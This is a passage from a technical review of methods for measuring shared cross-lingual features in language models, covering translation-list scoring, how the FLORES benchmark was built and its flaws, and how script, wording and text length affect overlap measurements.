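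An invented example shows how the vote works. Take the concept "tomorrow" in Dumas and colleagues' five input languages. Spanish "mañana" can mean either tomorrow or morning, and so can "morgen" in German and Dutch, apart from the capital letter that German gives the noun. Russian and Chinese have separate words. Say that an ambiguous word has a strength of 0.5 for each meaning and an unambiguous one has a strength of 1 for "tomorrow". The average strengths are then

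$$\text{tomorrow: } \frac{3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1}{5} = 0.7 \qquad \text{morning: } \frac{3 \times 0.5}{5} = 0.3$$

The two meanings tie with Spanish alone, but "tomorrow" is clearly ahead with five languages. Adding these numbers makes sense only if "tomorrow" has roughly the same direction in all five languages. Averaging also works less well when languages share the same ambiguity. If only Spanish were ambiguous, the result would be 0.9 to 0.1 in favor of "tomorrow".

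A successful average doesn't prove that every language in it represents the concept in the same way. If two of the five languages shared a representation and the other three each had a different one, the direction shared by the two would keep two fifths of its strength in the average. That might be enough for the average to work, because the other three would not reinforce one another. Researchers could check by leaving out one language at a time. Results from Körner and colleagues already suggest that languages differ, since patching helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian.

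The examples of "avocat" and "tour" do little to weaken the claim that shared representations exist, but they are a good reason not to treat the size of the improvement as a measure of how much languages share.

### Correct answers marked wrong, and wrong answers marked correct

Scoring can also introduce errors. When the right answer is "flower", Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of every token that could begin it, such as "f", "fl" and "flow". Dumas and colleagues do this for every synonym on BabelNet's list. The method is quick and gives a probability instead of a simple right or wrong, but the model may be about to write a different word that starts the same way. Körner and colleagues give the example of "organ" and "organizer", and avoid the problem by letting the model finish the word before they score it.

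Unrelated words often share a first token. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, studied how OpenAI's tokenizers divide words in 41 languages. GPT-4's tokenizer starts both "baton" and "bathe" with "bat". It splits French "canard" (duck) into "can" and "ard", and "lapin" (rabbit) into "lap" and "in". The Arabic words for "lost" and "corn" have no letters in common but share a first token, because that token covers only part of a letter. English was the only language in which most of the words were single tokens, so scoring by the first token is probably less reliable in the other languages.

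Dumas and colleagues discard a pair of concepts, such as "book" and "lemon", if any of the relevant words begin with the same token. This prevents the worst error, which is counting a word for one concept as a word for the other. A third word can still be counted as "book" if it begins with the same token.

This invented example combines both kinds of error. A model translates 100 French words into English and expresses the right concept for 70 of them. For 15 of those 70, it uses a valid synonym missing from the researchers' list, such as "lawyer" for "attorney", and none of these synonyms starts with the same token as the listed word. Of the 30 wrong answers, 6 start with the same token as the right one. One of these could be the French word "coin", copied instead of translated as "corner", if the tokenizer starts both words with "co".

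| How the researchers score the answers | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Whole word, one accepted translation | 55 |
| Whole word, every valid synonym | 70 |
| First token, one accepted translation | 61 |
| First token, every valid synonym | 76 |

The model is the same in every row, but its score ranges from 55 to 76. Missing synonyms lower the estimate, and coincidences in the first token raise it. With other numbers, the two errors could cancel out, and the researchers would get 70 despite both errors.

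These errors can also distort comparisons between languages. In Körner and colleagues' results, a larger share of the Russian errors differed from the expected word only in grammar, such as a plural instead of a singular, probably because Russian words have so many forms. Counting only exact whole-word matches could therefore make Russian look worse than Chinese even if the model conveyed the concept equally well in both.

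### Words that look the same in two languages

A shared spelling can help a model even when the meanings are unrelated. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, studied this in Dutch and English. Some words, such as "winter", have the same spelling and meaning in both languages. False friends, such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch, share only the spelling.

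A language model starts processing each token from an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns for that token. Škrjanec and colleagues trained several small models on about 400 million tokens, three quarters of them Dutch. In some models, "brand" had one embedding for both languages, and in others it had one for each. The researchers then measured surprisal, which is lower when the model finds a word easier to predict:

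$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$$

They compared each word with a control word that exists in only one of the languages, in the same position in the same sentence. When the two languages shared one embedding for a word, the word was easier for the model to predict than its control, whether or not its meanings in the two languages matched. When the languages had separate embeddings, neither the words with matching meanings nor the false friends, whose meanings differ, were reliably easier to predict. Bilingual people, by contrast, usually read words with matching meanings, such as "winter", faster than other words, but read false friends more slowly or at the same speed.

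The false friends' advantage in Dutch sentences seems to come mainly from frequency. A model with one embedding for "brand" can learn it from both Dutch and English text. When Škrjanec and colleagues took the false friends' English frequency into account, the estimated advantage fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. But this analysis can't fully isolate frequency, because the Dutch control words never occur in English, so having an English frequency and being a false friend almost always go together.

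They also compared each model's activity for a word in Dutch sentences with its activity for the same word in English sentences. The two were more similar when the word had a single embedding, even for false friends. Ordinary language models normally use the same tokens for "brand" in every language, so the word could look partly shared between Dutch and English when only its spelling is. But these were small models built for the experiment, and similarity of activity is a different measure from feature overlap, so the study doesn't show how much homographs raise that overlap in a large model.

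Results for words like "animal" are harder to interpret, because French and English share both the spelling and the meaning. If the same features respond in both languages, researchers can't tell whether the spelling or the meaning is responsible. They can avoid most of the problem by leaving such words out or by comparing languages with different scripts.

### What picturable nouns leave out

Words for things people can picture, such as an ant, suit a translation list because people mostly agree on what to call them. These words can still be ambiguous. English "nail" and German "Nagel" can each mean a fingernail or a metal fastener, but French uses "ongle" for the first and "clou" for the second. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts, and that more complex concepts, or ones that exist in only one language, might behave differently.

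Körner and colleagues' list is broader and includes abstract or rare nouns, such as "afterworld" and "acetylcholine", but it too contains only nouns. They excluded other words because earlier work suggested that word classes behave differently. Schut (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1, a later Meta model, continued a French sentence about a boat. In the logit lens, the nouns for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the model wrote them in French, but the other parts of speech did not. That is one sentence, and a word could rely on shared features without ever appearing in English. But if the pattern is common, a list of nouns will make the model look more dependent on English than it is with ordinary text.

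Verbs and prepositions are harder to put on a list. English uses "run" for races, companies and baths, while French has a different verb for each. Researchers could choose one French verb and lose the other meanings, or accept several and risk a list of translations as loose as the one for "acid". Leaving such words out makes the experiment cleaner but also removes many of the words that correspond least well between the languages.

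Context removes much of the ambiguity. In an invented example, "avocat" on its own activates 12 features: 5 for lawyers, 4 for avocados and 3 for French. "Lawyer" activates the same 5 features for lawyers and 3 for English. The overlap is 5/(12 + 8 − 5) = 0.33. If "avocat" appears in a sentence about a trial and the avocado features stay inactive, the overlap rises to 5/(8 + 8 − 5) = 0.45. A list of isolated words could therefore underestimate what a model shares between two languages when it reads whole sentences.

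## How was FLORES made, and what is in its sentences?

Whole sentences give words context that translation lists lack. Researchers who want the same sentences in many languages often use FLORES. Deng and colleagues used it to look for language-specific features, and Karne took the sentences for the Serbian comparison from its current version, FLORES+. But researchers at Meta built FLORES to test translation software, and some choices that suited that purpose affect counts of shared features.

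### From English articles to 200 languages

In *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe how they made a version in 101 languages. Ten people in their lab chose 3,001 sentences from 842 English articles. About a third of the sentences came from Wikinews (news reports), a third from Wikijunior (non-fiction for children up to 12) and a third from Wikivoyage (a travel guide). They usually took three to five sentences in a row from each article. The average sentence has 21 words.

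Translation agencies produced the other versions, and software checked them before any human review. The most common problem was that translators had copied from online translation engines, which the instructions forbade. The software flagged a sentence if it was very similar to one engine's output. Where a second engine covered the language, the sentence also had to be much less similar to the second engine's output. If the software flagged more than 10% of the sentences in a language, the agency had to translate again.

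A separate agency then counted the errors, weighted them by severity and gave each language a score out of 100. Goyal and colleagues accepted a language's translations once they scored 90, and 45 languages needed at least one round of retranslation. Under the guidelines, reviewers treat unnatural wording as an error, but they also penalise translators who change the English word order merely out of preference. The word-order rule probably kept translations closer to the English.

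*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) extended the collection to 204 languages as FLORES-200. Translators had to be native speakers with several years of experience, and reviewers checked a 20% sample of each finished translation. Anyone can download 2,009 of the sentences, while Meta kept the other 992 on a server for testing. Researchers have since added languages such as Tuvan and Erzya to the collection, which is now called FLORES+.

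### Why researchers who study model internals use it

FLORES has the same sentences in every language it covers, so researchers can compare any two of those languages, such as Xhosa and Zulu, without finding new texts. Because people translated the sentences, a study of one language model is also less likely to measure patterns that another model introduced.

Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, chose FLORES for its quality and its range of languages. They wanted to estimate how well models trained mainly on English work in other languages. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activity over all the tokens, giving later tokens more weight. They then checked whether each English sentence and its translation were more similar to each other than to any other sentence in the opposite language:

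$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij},\, c_{ji}\}\right)$$

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between sentence *i* in the other language and sentence *j* in English. The expression after the sum is 1 when the correct pair has a higher similarity than the incorrect pairs it is compared with, and 0 otherwise, so μ is the share of sentences matched correctly using the model's activity.

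Averaged over nine models, this score was 0.30 with FLORES and 0.18 with Bible verses. Some of the gap may come from the languages, since the FLORES figure covers 116 and the Bible figure 101. The gap also varies by model, and Llama 2 scored slightly higher with the Bible, so researchers can't correct for the choice of text by subtracting a fixed amount. The score compares a model's whole activity, so it isn't a measure of feature overlap.

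### Half of the sentences are about travel

Goyal and colleagues sorted the sentences into ten topics. Travel is the topic of 1,529 of the 3,001 sentences, or 51%. Politics, science and crime together account for another 979, health for 67 and nature for 45. Since Wikivoyage supplied only 1,002 sentences, at least 527 of the travel sentences came from news reports or children's books.

Nobody has measured how this mixture affects feature overlap, but it limits which features a study can count. Features for legal contracts, jokes or family arguments may rarely activate on FLORES sentences, so a study that uses only FLORES can't show whether languages share them. If languages share these features less often than features for hotels and elections, FLORES will make the model look more language-independent than it is, and if they share them more often, FLORES will make it look less so.

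Translation scores give some evidence that FLORES prose is unlike other text. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) further trained one of Meta's translation models on traditional narratives, dictionary examples and filtered web data in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases match a reference translation. From Jinghpaw into English, the model's score fell from 12.8 to 6.9 on FLORES+, but rose from 17.4 to 23.4 on everyday dialogues and from 2.3 to 12.9 on narratives. This is an effect on a benchmark, and some of it may come from errors in the Jinghpaw version of FLORES+. Still, it is a reason not to assume that FLORES results will hold for stories or conversation.

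Using consecutive sentences also makes the effective sample smaller than the number of sentences suggests. Kargaran and colleagues used the first 100 sentences of one part of FLORES. If the file keeps each article's sentences together, those 100 come from about 28 articles, and sentences from the same article are likely to activate some of the same features. Clark's objection therefore applies to the articles as well as the sentences.

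The order of the sentences also affects the unrelated-text baseline. The part that Kargaran and colleagues used has 1,012 sentences from 281 articles. If a researcher paired each sentence with the next one, both would come from the same article in 731 of 1,011 pairs, or 72%. Those pairs would share a subject, so the baseline would be too high and the languages would seem to share less meaning than they do. Pairing sentences at random avoids nearly all such pairs.

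### How good are the translations?

Taguchi and colleagues had one native speaker of each of four languages check the first 50 sentences of FLORES+. They calculated two quality scores because Goyal and colleagues had not explained exactly how they calculated theirs. The first gives a sentence full marks if it is correct, two thirds for a minor error, one third for a major error and nothing for a critical one. The second spreads the penalties over all the words, which usually gives a higher result.

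| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Sentences with critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

Only Asante Twi reaches 90, and only on the second score. With one reader and 50 sentences per language, these figures are rough, and another reader might have been more lenient. But some of the Jinghpaw errors are too serious for a lenient reader to accept. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement, because the right to protest has to be balanced against the traffic building up. In the Jinghpaw version, the police tell people to move sideways and to organise the houses that are blocking the way.

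A translation can get a low score even if it keeps the original meaning. In South Azerbaijani, 29 of the 50 sentences had spelling errors. The reader reported that the translators had consistently misused an invisible character that keeps certain letters apart. This mistake can change how a model divides the words into tokens, but a person can usually still understand the sentence.

Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, reviewed more text. Volunteers who were native speakers corrected 632 of the 997 Hausa sentences in one part of FLORES, but only 70 of the 1,012 in the other. For isiZulu the figures were 190 and 226. In Northern Sotho they corrected 6 to 7% of each part. In Xitsonga they corrected only one part, changing 8% of its sentences. Both Hausa parts came from the same translation project, so the ninefold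 difference may reflect how the volunteers reviewed each part as well as the quality of the translations.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also suspected that some of the Hausa text was machine-translated. They compared it with Google Translate's output and found few exact matches, but several of the same wrong word choices. The comparison is inconclusive because Google Translate may have changed since the translators did their work. Some machine-translated sentences could have passed Goyal and colleagues' automatic check, which allowed up to 10% of a language's sentences to be flagged as copies.

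For Burmese, Aung, Montalan and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate the English sentences again instead of just correcting the existing translations. They did this in *BURMESE-SAN* to include FLORES+ in a set of tests for language models. They say the existing translations were of low quality, but they are describing three datasets together, so we can't tell how many of the FLORES+ sentences were wrong.

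Some versions may not be in the language they are labelled as. Abdulmumin and colleagues list problems that users had reported publicly, including Mandarin text in the Cantonese file. A researcher who compared that file with the Mandarin one would be comparing Mandarin with itself. Users also reported that the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni, Najdi and Moroccan Arabic versions were too similar to Standard Arabic. Costa-jussà and colleagues report that agencies made the first three by adapting the Standard Arabic text instead of translating from English, which explains part of the similarity. High overlap between these versions may therefore reflect the editing rather than how the model represents Arabic dialects.

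### What do errors do to the overlap?

None of these reviews examined a model's features, so the effect of translation errors on overlap is an inference. In Karne's study, the corrected translations gave similar results to the rest, but most of the errors were small and both languages have plenty of online text.

A mistranslation removes meaning that the two texts should have in common, so it should lower the overlap. Karne's English–Russian overlaps, 0.39 for paraphrases and 0.13 for unrelated sentences, give a rough idea of the size. If a fraction *m* of the pairs were so badly translated that they were effectively unrelated, the average would be

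$$0.39(1-m) + 0.13m = 0.39 - 0.26m$$

With *m* at 2%, the average would fall by only 0.005. With *m* at 26%, the share of Jinghpaw sentences with critical errors, it would fall to 0.32. The true effect of those sentences should be smaller, because even a critical error usually preserves some of the meaning. However, the major errors would also lower the average.

For French or Chinese, then, a few bad translations probably don't matter much. They matter more when a study compares large and small languages. Models are trained on less text in Jinghpaw than in French, so there is reason to expect them to share fewer features between Jinghpaw and English. But the Jinghpaw translations are also worse, at least in the sentences that Taguchi and colleagues checked. Less training text and worse translations would both lower the measured overlap, and researchers can't separate the two effects until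 someone corrects the translations.

### Names that stay the same

News reports and travel guides contain many names, dates and numbers. Translators often leave these unchanged when the target language uses the Latin alphabet, so the English sentence and its translation share some tokens before the model processes any meaning.

Taguchi and colleagues tested how much the names in FLORES sentences affect translation scores. They had GPT-4o find the names in each English sentence, and submitted only those names as the "translation". BLEU penalises translations that are too short, so they added the word "dummy" 50 times to each translation. For languages written in the Latin alphabet, these fake translations had an average BLEU score of 0.29.

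They call this result non-trivial, but it is small. Their other scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, and 0.29 only makes sense on the same scale. The unmodified translation model scored 12.8 on FLORES+ from Jinghpaw into English. However, the score is hard to interpret because the padding lowers it. If a sentence has two one-word names that match the reference, the other 50 words in the fake translation are all wrong, so at most 4% of its words match. The experiment shows that many names are identical in the translations, but not how much those names help a real system.

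Their effect on feature overlap could be larger, but nobody has measured it. In an invented example, two translated texts each activate 100 features and share 25 of them, so their overlap is 25/175 = 0.14. If a street name and a time of day, such as "Whitehall" and "11:29", were added to both texts and activated the same 10 additional features in each, the overlap would rise to 35/185 = 0.19.

The usual baseline doesn't remove this increase, because an unrelated sentence has different names. As with "animal" in French and English, researchers can't tell whether the 10 features respond to the meaning or only to the spelling. The increase affects counts over the whole text more than counts at the last token, which is rarely part of a name.

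The number of tokens that translations share depends partly on script. The Japanese version writes "Aldwych", a London place name, in Japanese characters, and according to Taguchi and colleagues it uses an unusual transliteration. The English and Japanese sentences therefore share fewer tokens than the English and Spanish ones, even if the model represents the meaning of all three equally well.

Translators into languages with the Latin alphabet don't always copy names either. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the Hausa translators had rendered "Planned Parenthood", the American health organisation, with the words for "planned" and "parents". The isiZulu translators had translated "Whitehall" word for word. The corrections restored the English names, so they probably raised the overlap both by repairing the meaning and by adding identical tokens.

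Researchers could measure how much of the overlap comes from names by replacing them. For example, they could change "Whitehall" to "Oxford Street" in a copy of a sentence, then compare the English original with the translation of each version. If the overlap is lower for the changed version, the difference comes from the name. They could also use unrelated sentences that contain the same name as a baseline, which would then include the overlap due to the name.

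### English at the centre

With few exceptions, translators made the FLORES versions in other languages, such as French, Chinese and Zulu, directly from the English sentences. A French–Chinese pair therefore consists of two translations of the same English sentence, while an English–French pair consists of an original and its translation.

This can make English look special even when the model treats all languages alike. Suppose an English sentence activates 20 features, and each translation keeps 18 of them and activates 2 new ones. English and French then have an overlap of 18/22 = 0.82. If the French and Chinese translators depart from the English independently, their texts will share about 20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2 features, an overlap of 16.2/23.8 = 0.68. The difference comes entirely from how the texts were made, but someone might take it as evidence that English is the model's central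 language.

The translators may depart from the English in some of the same ways, though. An English pun is hard to keep in either French or Chinese, so both translators may drop it. Both may also follow the order of the English sentence where a French or Chinese writer would have begun differently. Such similarities raise the French–Chinese overlap. We don't know which effect is larger, because nobody seems to have measured how either one affects features. To test this directly, researchers could have professionals translate sentences originally written in French into English and Chinese, then check whether French now has the highest overlap with the other two.

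Goyal and colleagues used English because many smaller editions of Wikipedia have few well-written articles, and because there aren't enough translators to cover thousands of language pairs directly. They acknowledged that translated text has peculiarities, but expected these to matter little while translation systems still made severe errors in small languages. That was a reasonable argument about scoring translation software in 2021, but it doesn't cover how translated style affects a model's features.

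### Has the model seen the sentences before?

The English sentences come from public websites, and anyone can download most of the translations. Training data taken from the web probably includes at least some of this text.

Exposure to these sentences in training could raise or lower the overlap in features between languages, though both effects are inferences. If a model has learned an English sentence together with its French translation, the two may activate more of the same features than a new pair would. If it has memorised only the English, the English may activate features tied to its familiar wording that the French would not.

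Kargaran and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from Bible text. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found exact Bible sentences in 92 times as many documents as FLORES sentences. They also correlated their matching scores with results on three multilingual tests. The correlation was 0.93 for FLORES and 0.88 for the Bible when they averaged over all tokens, and 0.93 and 0.77 when they used only the last token.

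Their explanation is that a model that has memorised a verse uses the last token mainly to predict the next word of the Bible, and less to represent what the verse means. They did not test this directly, and Bible text differs from FLORES in other ways, such as old spelling. But if they are right, researchers who count features at the last token should be especially careful with famous texts. FLORES looks much safer than the Bible in this respect, but the search doesn't establish that it is safe for newer models, whose training text is mostly secret.

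### Other collections of sentences

Several collections avoid one or more of these problems. Microsoft researchers made NTREX-128 from English news stories, so it has the same English-centred design as FLORES and a narrower range of topics. Google researchers made WMT24++, which also starts from English but includes literature, social media and speech. Meta's BOUQuET instead starts from new paragraphs that its writers composed in several languages other than English, partly so that models would not have seen them already.

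Costa-jussà and colleagues also made a smaller collection, NLLB-MD, with 3,000 English sentences from each of four domains. It covers only six other languages, but it includes all six in every domain.

| Collection | Source language | Translators | Domain | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | English | Professionals | News, children's non-fiction, travel | 204 |
| NTREX-128 | English | Professionals | News | 128 |
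| WMT24++ | English | Professionals | News, literature, social media, speech | 55 |
| NLLB-MD | English | Professionals | News, scripted talks, informal chat, health | 6, plus English |
| Parallel Bible text | Hebrew, Aramaic and Greek, often through another translation | Many people over centuries | Religious | 1,401 combinations of language and script, in the set that Kargaran and colleagues made |
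| BOUQuET | Several languages other than English | Professionals and volunteers | Several, in whole paragraphs | Grows as people add translations |

Bible text covers by far the most languages, but Kargaran and colleagues used only 103 verses so that every language would have the same ones. They warn that verses don't always match exactly and that some versions use outdated spelling. Arabic Bibles, for example, often include vowel marks that modern writers leave out.

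The best dataset depends on which problem a researcher wants to rule out. NLLB-MD would suit a test of whether topic matters, because a researcher could measure the overlap between English and Russian separately for chat, health and news. BOUQuET would suit a test of whether English looks central only because the FLORES sentences were first written in English. Using either dataset alongside FLORES, with the same model and counting rule, would let researchers measure some of what they now have to infer.

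## How much overlap comes from wording, script and length rather than meaning?

A sentence and its translation differ in language, usually in wording and length, and often in script. Any of these differences can change which features activate, even if the meaning stays the same. Karne's 2026 study of English, Russian and Serbian measured the effects of wording, script and language in one model with one counting rule, so the three effects can be compared directly.

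### One sentence in twelve versions

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, about 100 from each of its three sources. Each sentence had four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated FLORES+ sentence in the same language and script, within three words of the original's length, for a total of 3,600 texts.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and translated the paraphrases, and about a third of the English ones needed more than one attempt to pass an automatic check of their meaning. Native speakers accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian without changes. Two readers per language judged the same 100 sentences, and they agreed on whether to correct a sentence in all 100 cases for English, 89 for Russian and 77 for Serbian.

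The model was Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. At every layer, Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each text. The table gives the average overlaps, and its last column converts them into a number of shared features, assuming each text has 22 active features.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
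| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and the same text in Latin letters | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian translations, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

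The overlap is still three times the baseline when the script, language and wording all change, so a good part of it must come from meaning.

Karne repeated the measurements on two smaller Gemma 3 models and on Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs other researchers had trained differently. In all three, changing the script had less effect than changing the language, and texts with the same meaning overlapped well above the baseline. However, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts averaged 0.48 in Llama, compared with 0.73 in the original model with its own SAEs. The order of the effects therefore seems more general than their sizes.

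### About half of what a paraphrase keeps

The paraphrase ceiling gives a better sense of what 0.39 means. Karne doesn't combine the figures in this way, but the published averages are enough to do it:

$$\frac{0.39 - 0.13}{0.63 - 0.13} = 0.52$$

The overlap between an English sentence and its English paraphrase is 0.50 above the baseline. When the paraphrase is in Russian, about half of that remains. The comparison is unusually well matched because the Russian paraphrases are translations of the English ones, so they share the same rewording and add a change of language and script.

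The fraction of 0.52 is probably too low, though, because the 0.13 baseline is right only for the numerator. That baseline comes from English sentences paired with unrelated Russian ones, while the ceiling in the denominator comes from two English texts. Two unrelated English sentences probably share more than 0.13 of their features, since features for English itself can respond to both. The denominator should therefore use an English–English baseline, which Karne doesn't report. If that baseline were 0.20, the fraction would be 0.26/0.43 = 0.60, and if it were 0.30, the fraction would be 0.26/0.33 = 0.79.

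The average over all 62 layers also hides differences between layers. The English–Russian overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, while the overlap between English paraphrases stayed roughly flat. If the ceiling and the baseline at the peak are close to their averages, the fraction there is 0.44/0.50 = 0.88, so an English sentence would share almost as much with a Russian paraphrase as with an English one.

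### Translators also choose words

The Serbian and Russian texts are separate professional translations of an English sentence, so they may differ in wording as well as language. Karne treats the comparison between them as a change of language alone. If the English says that a match "started late", one translator might keep that phrase while the other writes that the start "was delayed". Rewording an English sentence lowered the overlap to 0.63, so the translators' choices could account for part of the drop to 0.50.

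Researchers could measure how much the translators' wording matters by having several people translate the same sentences into Russian and measuring the overlap between their versions. That overlap would be a better ceiling for the Serbian–Russian figure than 1.0. Serbian and Russian are closely related, though, so two more distant languages might share less, even with perfectly matched wording.

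A baseline should match the main comparison in everything except meaning. When script is the subject, the baseline should therefore pair a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic with an unrelated Serbian sentence in Latin letters. Karne used an unrelated Russian sentence for the script comparison and the unrelated Serbian one for the comparison between languages. Swapping the two baselines would fix this without new measurements.

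### Two alphabets for one language

*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) also used Serbian, on a smaller scale, with 30 groups of sentences. It describes the two scripts as about equally common in everyday life, while Karne cites an estimate of roughly 70% Latin to 30% Cyrillic. In either case, the model was probably trained on plenty of text in both scripts.

Changing the alphabet changes nearly all the tokens. Gemma's tokenizer uses 2.26 tokens per word for Serbian in Cyrillic and 1.98 for the same text in Latin letters, compared with 1.24 for English. Karne found that sentences with a bigger difference in token count had a lower overlap between scripts, but the difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. This is good evidence that the number of tokens matters little when researchers count features at the last token. The comparison can't rule out an effect of the tokens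 themselves, because it has no sentences with the same tokens in both scripts.

Most FLORES sentences end in a full stop, so the last token is usually the same whatever the script or language. In the earliest layers, the model has had little chance to bring information from the rest of the sentence to that token, so the active features may respond mainly to the punctuation. This would help explain why Karne found high overlap in the early layers for both the script and the language comparisons. It also means that we can learn little from the 0.73 figure about the features that respond to the words and letters themselves.

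The middle and late layers are more informative, and Karne also tested individual features in them. These features responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and their automatically written labels described content, such as "airport". If such a feature tracks meaning, it should also respond to the Serbian version. The table shows how often these features did not.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
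|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

English has an advantage because every feature in the test had already responded to the English original, so Karne treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer, since neither was used to choose the features. The features failed to respond to Serbian Cyrillic more often than to Serbian Latin, even though the Russian texts should, if anything, have favoured features that work in Cyrillic. This gap grew from almost nothing at layer 16 to 9 percentage points at layer 53. Script therefore has a small effect on the average overlap but a clear effect on some shared features, especially late in the model.

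### Why romanised text gives a different answer

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about script. They used software to romanise FLORES+ sentences (rewrite them in Latin letters) in languages such as Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean, then compared the features for the original and romanised texts in four Llama and Gemma models. The overlap was typically below 0.3. Romanised text also had almost no overlap with English, so a shared alphabet alone didn't produce shared features. Even removing accents and other marks from the romanised text changed many of the features.

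These results conflict with Karne's less than they seem to, because the two studies counted different features. Verma and colleagues counted only features associated with particular languages. Their filter, much the same as Andrylie and colleagues', excludes features for particular topics, such as airports. The remaining features track which language and script a text is in, so it is not surprising that many of them change with the script.

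An invented example shows how much the results of the two methods can differ. A Hindi sentence activates 20 features, 16 for its content and 4 for Hindi in its usual script. The romanised version also activates 20, but shares only 14 of the content features and none of the Hindi ones with the original. The overlap is 14 of 26 distinct features, or 0.54, when every feature is counted, and zero when only the language features are.

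The texts also differ in how natural they are. Serbian speakers write in Latin letters every day, while text romanised by software may look unlike anything in the model's training data. Karne objects that romanisation changes the script and makes the text less natural at the same time. Romanisation can also remove information, because many Chinese characters have the same pronunciation and look identical once romanised, especially without tone marks.

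Verma and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that overlap was low because the models didn't understand the romanised text. They had the models translate it into English and scored the results with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close a translation is to a reference. Llama 3 8B scored 0.67 on romanised Russian, compared with 0.75 on ordinary Russian, so it clearly understood most of the romanised text. This is strong evidence against that explanation for Russian. The evidence is weaker for Hindi, where the score fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and for Japanese, where it fell from 0.67 to 0.14. We would expect low overlap in Japanese if the model couldn't read the text. Overlap was also higher in Llama 3 8B, at about 0.25, than in the much weaker 1B model, at about 0.11. Better understanding may therefore increase the overlap between scripts, although it remained low in both models.

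The features that depend on script seem to affect what the model writes. In the 1B model, Verma and colleagues took the neurons associated with Hindi only in its usual script and replaced their activity with their average activity on English. The model often switched from Hindi to fluent English. Doing the same to neurons associated with Hindi in both scripts had only a mild effect.

Two scripts may still be connected inside a model even if their language features overlap little. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) suggests that models may pass through something close to the romanised form before they write in another script. The best way to explain the difference between the Russian and Serbian figures would be to count every feature for romanised Russian and apply the language filter to the two Serbian scripts. If the difference comes mainly from which features were counted, the Russian figure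 should rise and the Serbian one should fall.

### Counting across whole paragraphs

The antonym study also compared longer texts, using paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. At each layer, it counted every feature that was active anywhere in the text.

Overlap was low at the beginning and end of the model and higher in the middle. The researchers' explanation is that the model has to convert words into meanings at the start and back into words at the end. Karne found the reverse in early layers for Serbian and Russian, probably because the two studies counted features differently. A count over the whole paragraph includes features for each word, and English and Chinese have almost no words in common. A count at the final full stop leaves out most of these features.

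Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model and reported that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. We would expect this if the smaller model relies more on shared spelling to connect English and French, but the experiment didn't vary script separately from language.

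### Longer texts can overlap more by chance

Six months later, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) revisited these results in *Circuits Updates* and noticed that the overlap increased with text length. This could happen even if the model represented no meaning, because a longer text gives every feature more chances to activate.

Suppose that each feature responds to each token with probability *p*, independently of everything else. The probability *q* that it responds at least once in *n* tokens is

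$$q = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For two unrelated texts of this length, a feature is active in both with probability *q*², and in at least one with probability 2*q* − *q*². With a large dictionary, the expected overlap is close to the ratio of the two:

$$J \approx \frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

With *p* = 0.01, the overlap between unrelated texts rises steeply with length.

| Tokens in each text | Chance that a feature responds at least once | Overlap between unrelated texts |
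|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

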